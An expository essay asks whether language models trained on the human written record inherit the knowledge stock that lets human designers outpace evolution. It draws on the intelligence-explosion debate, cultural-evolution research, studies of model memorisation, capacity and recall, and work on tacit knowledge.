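# Whether AI trained on the human written record inherits designers' knowledge advantage

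## Why designers are faster than evolution, and why AI might be faster still

Natural selection took millions of years to produce wings, eyes and immune systems through random variation and the uneven survival of the variants, while people produced aircraft, cameras and vaccines within a few centuries. Since the early 1990s, some writers on artificial intelligence have used this difference in speed to predict that machine designers will outpace human designers, as humans outpaced evolution.

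Whether the forecast follows depends on why humans are fast. They are fast partly because their brains let them reject a design without building it, and partly because they can use what earlier people found out. An engineer designing a bridge already has calculus, steel, tables of loads and the histories of bridges that fell down. A population's *knowledge stock* is everything it has learned and can still use. The *written record* is the part of that stock that exists as text, code, formulas and other digitised documents, and today's leading AI systems are trained on a great deal of it. If the stock explains most of human speed, those systems may have received an advantage that humans already have, and would need a further one to outpace humans.

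### The argument from evolution

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) made an early version of the argument in *Technological Singularity*. Animals can adapt and even invent, Vinge wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variant in the real world, where it lives or dies. Humans can test possibilities on a model of the world in their heads, and so solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from present-day humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

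Vinge's essay gives no measurement to support "thousands of times". Vinge also questioned whether speed alone is enough, distinguishing a human-equivalent mind that runs faster from a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight.

In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated evolution and intelligence as two cases of an *optimization process*, one that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. A random arrangement of a car's parts will almost never travel anywhere, so whatever produces cars must be a powerful optimization process. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts "in a single afternoon".

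Yudkowsky's explanation was that natural selection began by accident and has hardly improved its own method since, though it spent millions of years improving brains. Humans have not redesigned the brain. They have the same cortex as the first farmers, and science and writing changed only what it works on. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not have this limit, and Yudkowsky expected progress to look quite different once such an AI existed.

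What the programmer achieves in an afternoon depends on inherited knowledge as well as the programmer's own brain, so the example is less clean than it seems. The programmer uses a programming language, a compiler, an operating system and decades of other people's techniques, none of which the programmer worked out that day. *Optimization and the Singularity* grants the point in passing when it notes that what a cat learns dies with the cat, while human artefacts grow more complex because people pass skills on through language and writing.

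Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) described human engineers' advantage over natural selection more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that engineers work faster and need less computation per result, while selection has only mutation, recombination and hill climbing without foresight. He hypothesised that engineers have this advantage because they can reason abstractly about whole regions of a design space without testing each point.

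The same report gives reasons to expect more speed from machines. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only about a hundred sequential steps. A 2013 computer processor could run about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and noted that instruments limit the pace of some sciences. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

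### The knowledge that designers start with

Researchers who study cultural evolution explain human success differently. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people succeed because they learn from one another, so that know-how builds up over generations into tools and practices that no individual could invent in a lifetime. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain how one species came to live almost everywhere on land.

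Their best-known evidence comes from explorers who were intelligent but lacked the know-how to survive. Sir John Franklin's British expedition of 1845 carried an extensive library and three years of food. Ice trapped its ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and every man died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived at the same island in 1903, spent two winters there, and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the Northwest Passage.

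In a second, opposite case, a population lost part of its knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered that these things existed but could not make them for about forty years. The population shrank, although there were caribou and fish to catch. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew again.

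Neither case is a controlled experiment. Franklin's men were ill and had only two years, and people do not write about explorers who coped. But the Polar Inuit badly needed the tools, had two generations to work on the problem and knew roughly what the answer looked like. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone supplies designs when people need them. The history of maize is also evidence against this idea. Ancient Mexicans soaked maize in a solution of burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans and Americans dropped the step, and according to the *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* on the blog Slate Star Codex, about three million Americans fell ill before scientists identified the vitamins in 1937.

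Boyd and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a bow, which can vary in length, width, taper and curve. Near any reasonably good design the performance surface is almost flat, so about half of all small random changes help. Large random changes rarely help, because they have to point towards the distant best design by chance. It is therefore much easier to adjust a decent bow than to design one from nothing. An animal that cannot imitate may improve its design during its life, but its offspring start again from the design set by their genes. People can copy the improved bow and so, as Boyd and colleagues put it, "start their search closer to the best design".

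Tools have developed in small steps. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, trace the modern ship's rudder over more than five hundred years. Shipbuilders in the Baltic seem to have combined a fixed rudder from Norse trading ships with iron hinges that smiths had developed for castle and cathedral doors. The new rudder steered badly at first because it sat in turbulent water behind a rounded hull. Later builders reshaped sterns and added masts until it worked well. The three conclude, "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* adds that fairly weak individual intelligence, working in a population over generations, can produce more sophisticated adaptations than any single genius could.

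*Through Time and Across Traits*, a recent review, lists this explanation alongside other hypotheses about human evolution, which involve diet, climate, running and social manoeuvring. Some of those are about why humans have large brains at all, so they can also be true.

Measurements don't support any fixed ratio between the speed of cultural change and the speed of biological evolution. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrow points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as bodies over one year, and nearly six times as fast over 1,000 years. Boyd and colleagues cite a factor of about 50 from Perreault's work, but that figure counts change per generation, and many animals have much shorter generations than humans. Inside Science reported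 on another study in which novels, scientific articles, cars and songs changed at about the same speed as most of a dozen animal populations.

These studies track the dimensions or contents of existing things, not how long it takes to develop a new machine with many interdependent parts, which was Yudkowsky's example. They therefore cannot refute "thousands of times", but they do show that the number depends on what one measures and over what period.

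The economist Robin Hanson brought the same view of knowledge into the debate about AI. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, without ever becoming radically more productive than other teams. Hanson concluded that effective tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these small insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

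Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that this is weak evidence of how much a better brain is worth by itself, because there are many more humans and they can talk to each other. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky raised the worrying possibility that the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold a species crosses once. Suppose, for example, that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1 per cent multiplies a population's results enormously, and going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent multiplies them much less. Then a thousand individuals who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly could not outdo a hundred million who share a little.

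Yudkowsky replied that if speech and writing had already delivered most of the gain, the printing press should have added little, yet it seems to have added a great deal. He also thought it would be odd for so young a species to have crossed every important threshold already, given that AI systems could copy themselves and might pass complete skills to one another. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern adding to and sharing knowledge, and a machine that only holds the existing stock of human knowledge has not yet crossed a new threshold.

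### Starting advantage and speed of search

Numbers make the two explanations of human speed easier to compare. Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and exactly one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible designs works. A searcher who knows nothing has to try them one by one and will find the right one after about 524,000 trials on average.

A second searcher starts with 15 *bits* of relevant knowledge. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Fifteen halvings leave 32 candidates, so the average search takes about 16 trials. The second searcher is about 32,000 times faster, even though each trial takes just as long. A lead that comes from what a searcher knows when the search begins is a *starting advantage*.

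A third searcher has the same 15 bits of knowledge and runs each trial 100 times faster, so it is 100 times faster than the second. It is more than three million times faster than the searcher who knows nothing, but nearly all of that lead comes from knowledge it shares with the second.

| Searcher | Candidates left | Average trials | Average time, in ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge, ordinary speed | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | about 524,000 |
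| No knowledge, 100 times the speed | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | about 5,200 |
| 15 bits, ordinary speed | 32 | about 16 | about 16 |
| 15 bits, 100 times the speed | 32 | about 16 | about 0.16 |

If evolution is something like the first searcher and humans are the second, an AI that inherits human knowledge is at best the third. Its lead over humans comes from its speed, and we can't use the earlier 32,000-fold jump to estimate how fast it will be.

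Gaps in the stock of knowledge can cancel the machine's speed advantage. If the fast machine receives only 8 of the 15 bits, it faces 4,096 candidates and needs about 2,048 trials. These take it as long as 20 ordinary trials, which makes it slightly slower than the human. A wrong bit is worse than a missing one, because it rules out the half of the candidates that contains the answer.

The example also shows a limit on how much further knowledge can help with the same problem. With 32 candidates left, even complete knowledge would shorten the search by a factor of only about 16. On a harder problem with 40 yes-or-no choices, the same 15 bits leave more than 33 million candidates, so whoever acquires new knowledge faster can again gain a large lead.

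These figures are not estimates of how much faster humans are than evolution, because natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them rather than searching blindly. If each of the 20 choices improved the design by itself, a process that changed one choice at a time and kept every improvement would need to test at most 20 changes. When several parts are useless until all are in place, this method fails and the search takes much longer. Real organisms and machines fall between these extremes, so the ratio varies from problem to problem.

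### What a language model starts with

Among AI systems, the starting advantage matters most for *language models*, programs that take in text and calculate what is likely to come next. By repeating that step, they can write an essay, a proof or a computer program. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, often many billions of numbers, which together make up its *weights*.

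In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. The *inheritance*, the transfer of human knowledge to an AI system through the written record, happens mainly during pretraining. Reinforcement learning can add something that nobody wrote down, if good results score higher than bad ones.

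Vinge and Yudkowsky made their arguments before there were models trained on the human written record. Vinge wrote about machines that simulate faster, and Yudkowsky about machines that rewrite themselves. Neither based the forecast that machines would overtake humans on a machine that starts by learning from human writing. Some later writers reject the forecast for other reasons. Pope, for example, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is no guide to a sudden jump in AI.

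How much human knowledge reaches a model, and how much of what designers know was never written down? Can the model then discover things no human knew, retain them, and build on them faster than people do? If it can, a version of the predicted jump still occurs, driven by the knowledge the model adds to what it inherited. Otherwise, the model starts about where human designers start, and the jump is limited to however much faster it can search.

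## How a model takes in the written record

Before anyone could train a model on the web, the most ambitious plan for giving machines human knowledge was to type it in. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that looked for useful rules of thumb and could revise its own. He concluded that researchers overrated the architecture of AI programs, and that the programs learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge. He then started Cyc, whose staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a database by hand as formal statements. Lenat expected that with enough of these statements, programs would become good at asking questions, reading and learning for themselves.

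Hanson defended Lenat's plan in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, who thought Lenat was wasting his time on it. Hanson found it plausible that knowledge was the bottleneck. If architecture matters less than people think, he argued, one clever change to it is less likely to cause a sudden jump in ability. He also expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary human writing.

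Language models instead learn from web pages, books and code as people left them, mistakes included. By 2011 Hanson granted that Cyc might hold too little content, or content in the wrong format. Lenat was right that programs needed a huge stock of knowledge, but they got it from raw text rather than from Cyc, once researchers had a training task that works on such text.

### How prediction stores knowledge

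That task is to predict the next token. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that early in training it gives "Paris", the actual next word, a probability of 1 in 1,024. The training program calculates, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "Paris" more likely, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this on new text trillions of times.

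Bits can measure this improvement, just as they measured a searcher's knowledge. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1 in 1,024 is missing 10 bits, because it takes ten halvings to narrow 1,024 candidates to one. If the probability later rises to 1 in 2, the model is missing only one bit, and the other nine have passed from the text into its weights.

A model tends to learn whatever helps it predict text, without being told which parts of the text are facts. Knowing where a particular tower stands may help it predict one sentence, while knowing the rules of addition helps it predict the digits after the equals sign in any sum. Knowing how mathematicians argue helps it predict the next line of a proof, and knowing how engineers weigh two options helps it predict the next paragraph of a design report. The model therefore learns facts, methods and styles of reasoning through the same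 process.

A model with limited space gains more from learning a method than from memorising examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model which has learned to add can complete a sum that appears nowhere in its training text. In their experiments, small models trained on web text first memorised individual passages. Once there was more text than a model could hold, it memorised individual passages less and began to learn reusable patterns. When the training text was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had not been trained on. One theory, Morris and colleagues suggest, is that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples. If so, limited space is part of the reason models inherit methods.

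Isolated facts are harder to acquire, because one appearance is rarely enough. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked single facts through training. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and inserted passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrase.

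The probability jumped slightly each time the passage appeared, then lost most of that gain as training moved on to other text. The model retained a fact only if it appeared again before the rest of the gain faded. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from one appearance vanishes after 1,000 steps. Gains would then accumulate for a fact that appears every 100 steps, while a fact that appears every 5,000 steps would start from nothing each time, however long training lasts.

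Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between appearances of a fact that still lets a model learn it. They estimated the threshold by extending a fitted line, and they present its role in ordinary pretraining as a hypothesis. They measured their other results directly. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each appearance than one with 1 billion, but a model far into its training gained no more than one near the start. Models learned more at first from word-for-word repeats than from paraphrases but forgot it faster, so both ended at about the same level. A model therefore takes in what people write about constantly but may retain nothing usable from what they wrote down only once.

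### How much a model can hold

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need text whose information content they know exactly, so they cannot use real text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, so one person's attributes carry about 47 bits. The researchers trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million people, then calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict the biographies as well as it did.

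The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across different model shapes and kinds of data, but only after training had presented each fact 1,000 times. After 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through the data can present the same fact many times. A large crawl of the web, for example, might give the capital of the United States a million times.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact appeared 100 times in training. The factor dropped to 2 when they put a special token at the start of each useful passage, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, although nobody had told the model what the token meant. How well a model inherits the written record thus depends on how its developers sort and label it, as well as on how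 much of it they collect.

Morris and colleagues got a higher figure with random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried exactly 704 bits. The strings had no pattern, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

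Later measurements have widened the range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little to find the true limit. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each doubling of the facts required the same additional width.

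If that result held for large models, they could store far more than 2 bits per parameter. But it comes from tiny models with at most 49,920 facts, and the researchers counted separately the table that holds a list of numbers for each name, which grows with the number of names. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so in a larger test the table would have to hold much of the information. Two bits per parameter remains a reasonable working figure, within a factor of two or so.

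At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold about 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. One model from 2024 trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, 240 times what the trillion-parameter model could hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would hold 450 gigabytes, and the text would still be 133 times larger. A model can therefore keep only a selective, compressed version of its training text.

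The ratio makes the loss look worse than it is, because much of the text is repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total about 20.5 billion words, and guess that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is under 2 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of what the trillion-parameter model could hold. Such a model has ample room for the standard contents of every subject, but not for all the minor papers, old data sheets and local detail.

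How much of the written record a model retains depends on its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 questions, in seven grades of obscurity, about facts they cannot deduce, such as the year a particular museum was founded. A model that knows the rough era still needs about 9 more bits of information to give the exact year. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error.

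Reasoning and other skills behave differently. According to research that Li cites, the number of parameters a model needs for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. Better training can fit a method into fewer parameters, but not an arbitrary date. This mostly helps a model inherit a design tradition, since much of what an engineer learns is method. It helps less with the record of which alloys cracked and which bridges fell down.

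### What a model fails to recall

Scholarly references clearly show how well models recall obscure subjects, because anyone can check whether a publication exists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system checked nearly 9,000 references against library databases. Accuracy rose with a model's size and with the number of publications on the topic. Together, the two explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy among 16 models of known size. When models could not recall a real reference, they often invented one in perfect format, and nearly all the references from the smallest models were invented.

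Some of these failures involve facts that the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then either let it continue or asked it the question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models of early 2026, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them.

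The models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited, but it could directly recall 63 per cent of the stored rare facts and 85 per cent of the stored popular ones. When the models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

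These results sound more encouraging than Li's, but the two are consistent. Even a seldom-visited Wikipedia page belongs to an encyclopedia that developers take care to include in training data. To answer Li's hardest questions, a model must name the research area of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real item connected with that person's work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably.

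The order in which a text states a fact also affects what a model learns from it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used invented celebrities. The training text might say that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", always putting the name first. A model that had learned this could not then say who directed "A Journey Through Time".

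Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more text does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet may state many of them in only one order. Training on each passage both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, helped a great deal. Calderon and colleagues found that newer models still have the weakness, but in a milder form. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When models could choose from several answers, they did no worse on reversed questions, so they had stored the link.

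Reversal failures could matter to designers because a handbook lists properties under the name of a material, while a designer starts with the properties and looks for a material that has them. Whether these failures hurt real design work is an open question, and the gains from written-out reasoning suggest that a model can avoid many of them by working through the problem before it answers.

How a model responds when recall fails matters as much as how often recall fails. The firm Artificial Analysis tests both with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects including law, health, engineering and software. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68 per cent of the questions correctly. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right,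 which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent.

How much a model knows is separate from how often it guesses. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 questions in every 100 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which works out at about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the first version of the test appeared, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the best reached 13. The new version is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy.

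A confident error sets a designer back more than a gap in knowledge does, just as a wrong bit sets a searcher back more than a missing one. When a model declines to answer, the model or its user can still look the matter up.

### Looking things up

Models now routinely look things up. The model writes a search query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model then uses those documents to predict its answer, so its weights need not contain the fact. Earlier research that Smith and colleagues review found that models' memory was reliable only for well-known subjects, and that retrieving documents made up for this on other subjects. A model with a 250-gigabyte memory can therefore draw on much more of the written record if it can also search the web.

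A model that can search still needs knowledge stored in its weights. Calderon and colleagues argue that this knowledge is essential for speed, fluency and bringing ideas together across contexts. It also helps a model know what to search for. An engineer who has never heard of metal fatigue will not look it up, and a model needs enough in its weights to connect a cracked bracket with the right literature. Each fact a model looks up takes a query and some reading, and search cannot supply know-how that nobody wrote down.

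### One model and many specialists

Human designers cannot hold all recorded knowledge either, and the problem gets worse for them as the record grows. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) argued that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly in response, but both reduce what one person can do alone, so innovation depends more on teams, and growth may suffer. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) derived six predictions from this mechanism and found that data on individual inventors were consistent with all of them.

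A language model avoids much of this burden. Its developers pay to train it once, and every copy then has the same training in chemistry, contract law and Portuguese. Some of the burden remains, since Li's results imply that a larger stock of facts needs a larger model, but it falls on the company's computing budget rather than taking years of each new researcher's life.

The 20-choice design problem shows how much breadth can help. Suppose five specialists each know a different three of the 15 known bits. One specialist working alone faces 131,072 candidates and needs about 65,500 trials on average. If the five pool their knowledge, 32 candidates remain and about 16 trials are enough. A model that absorbed 12 of the 15 bits, having missed some of the rarer ones, faces 256 candidates and needs about 128 trials, far fewer than any one specialist but clearly more than the ideal team.

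Specialists on a real team need time to find each other, agree on terms and notice when a colleague's odd remark supplies what they were missing. A single model does not need that time. But specialists also know the obscure parts of their field, such as the minor papers, the people with 30 citations and the results that nobody managed to repeat, and today's models are weakest there. A model therefore starts with broader knowledge than a single human designer, but with less knowledge than humanity as a whole, because everything it absorbed came from people who collectively still know more.

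### A library or a collective mind

People who accept all these measurements still disagree about what has been inherited. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as a technology that lets people use information that others have accumulated, and reject the view that the models are intelligent agents in the making. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, compares large models with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

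The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has developed the argument further. Shalizi (2025) notes that culture always passes from one mind to another through something external, such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations, and that a cultural technology changes how it passes, as writing and printing did. In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) called generative AI a form of information retrieval and synthesis that works by formulas. Shalizi did not mean this as an insult, since much of human culture is formulaic too and traditions use formulas to preserve what works. Shalizi therefore calls the result "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

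The talk borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them unless they give it some lasting form. Intellect is the common property that builds up from many people's acts of intelligence, such as the alphabet, Barzun's example, which later generations can use without repeating the work. In these terms, pretraining gives a model a great deal of intellect, but how much intelligence comes with it is disputed.

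On a more generous reading, pretraining copies something close to humanity's collective intelligence, though in blurred form. Written text contains people's arguments, corrections and plans as well as their conclusions, so a model has to reproduce some of the thinking behind the text to predict it well. It has to do this for a far wider range of writers than any person could imitate. The same reasoning implies that a model that imitates human writing should level off near the best human performance unless further training or supporting software takes it past that level.

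The evidence on storage partly supports both sides. When a model invents a reference in flawless format, it seems to be only following a formula. But it does more than retrieve text when it completes a sum that no document contains, or when it shifts from memorising passages to learning general patterns, as Morris and colleagues measured. Shalizi's word "synthesis" allows for this, so the two sides disagree less about what models can do than about who directs the search.

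That difference matters for any race between human and machine designers. If a model is mainly a better library, its breadth speeds up the human designers who consult it. If it can choose its own questions and judge its own answers, it becomes a separate competitor with the same breadth, and its lead would depend on whether recombining old knowledge produces anything new.

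## Knowledge that was never written down

Designers use a good deal of knowledge that nobody recorded, and a model cannot inherit it from the written record. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not put into words. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright. The rest of the unrecorded knowledge is information that someone could have published but kept private, lost or never thought worth writing up.

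### What the laser papers left out

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes how other laboratories learned to build it, based on interviews at seven British and five North American laboratories. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. One British group built what looked like an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

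Collins later told Physics Today about one detail that the articles omitted. A circuit diagram shows a wire joining a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

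Once somebody knows that the wire matters, they can pass it on in one sentence. Other know-how is harder to write down, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) sorts it by the reason it goes unwritten. Scientists may hide their tricks, or journals may lack room for them. Two laboratories may pay attention to different details, so one fails to mention something the other doesn't know to ask about. Some things have to be shown or felt. A scientist may also do something important without noticing, and a visitor may pick up the habit without noticing it. Finally, people can do things such as speak grammatically without knowing how they do it, and Collins left open whether anyone will ever put this kind of knowledge fully into words.

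Language models still learned to write grammatically without needing a complete set of rules, because billions of sentences show the skill in use. A model can therefore learn a skill that nobody has explained to it if the results of that skill are in its training data, though laser-building left far fewer traces in text than grammar did.

Collins's sapphire case shows how long a skill can take to spread. A Moscow team had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when struck. Several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement and failed. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then worked with them in Glasgow. They succeeded in June 1999, during that colleague's second visit. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes only part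 of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Some Western scientists had doubted the Russian results, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

Some people believe that the decisive part of science is unwritten. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo about whether models like GPT-3 could do science, Yudkowsky argued that real science passes from mentor to student in "rare lineages and apprenticeships". He argued that China was getting little real science from its heavy spending on universities, doctorates and journals because it had few such lineages. Yudkowsky offered no data for this, and Collins's cases support a narrower claim, because they concern know-how about particular pieces of equipment, which spread through visits and phone calls. Yudkowsky's claim is about judgement, such as knowing which question to ask next, and researchers have since begun to test models on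 that.

### Failures, private files and paper archives

Researchers seldom publish their failures. The British group's failed laser is on record only because a sociologist was asking questions. A failure is useful to the next designer because it rules out a candidate. Suppose a designer in the 20-choice example has 32 candidates left, and other laboratories have tried ten of them without success. If those laboratories had published their results, 22 candidates would remain, and the average search would take about 11 trials instead of 16.

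Published successes also look tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that tests built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that laboratories deal with daily. OpenAI therefore built 100 routine tasks from raw experimental data.

Companies keep much of their know-how private. Two of the North American laboratories published papers on the TEA laser and welcomed visitors, but they gave engineers' drawings and continuing advice to the firms that had bought patent rights. Similar drawings, test logs and repair records are stored on company servers today. A model trained on public text has no access to them, and neither does a human designer who works elsewhere, so this gap is more between insiders and outsiders than between people and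 machines. An organisation can also give its own models access to its files. AAMC's *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner* describes custom-built agents that search past experiments to help researchers design new ones.

Other documents are public in principle but exist only on paper, and scanning them introduces errors. Even digitised text may have little effect on a model if it is in a language with few documents online. A model may be unable to use a technique described in only three reports in such a language, because models poorly retain facts that appear rarely in their training data.

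### Tests of practical know-how

Unrecorded knowledge can't be counted, so researchers estimate the gap by testing models on practical questions. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a set of multiple-choice questions, which they never published, on know-how whose absence could delay someone trying to make a biological weapon. Some answers were meant to be known only to people in the field, and others only to people who had tried the work themselves. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat 63 per cent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts achieved by consensus. On another set of troubleshooting questions, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists in their own specialties, according to a post published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

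Much of the knowledge that specialists regard as unwritten must therefore be written down somewhere, or follow from things that are. But the answers to these multiple-choice tests are already in words, so the tests provide little evidence about skills that nobody can describe.

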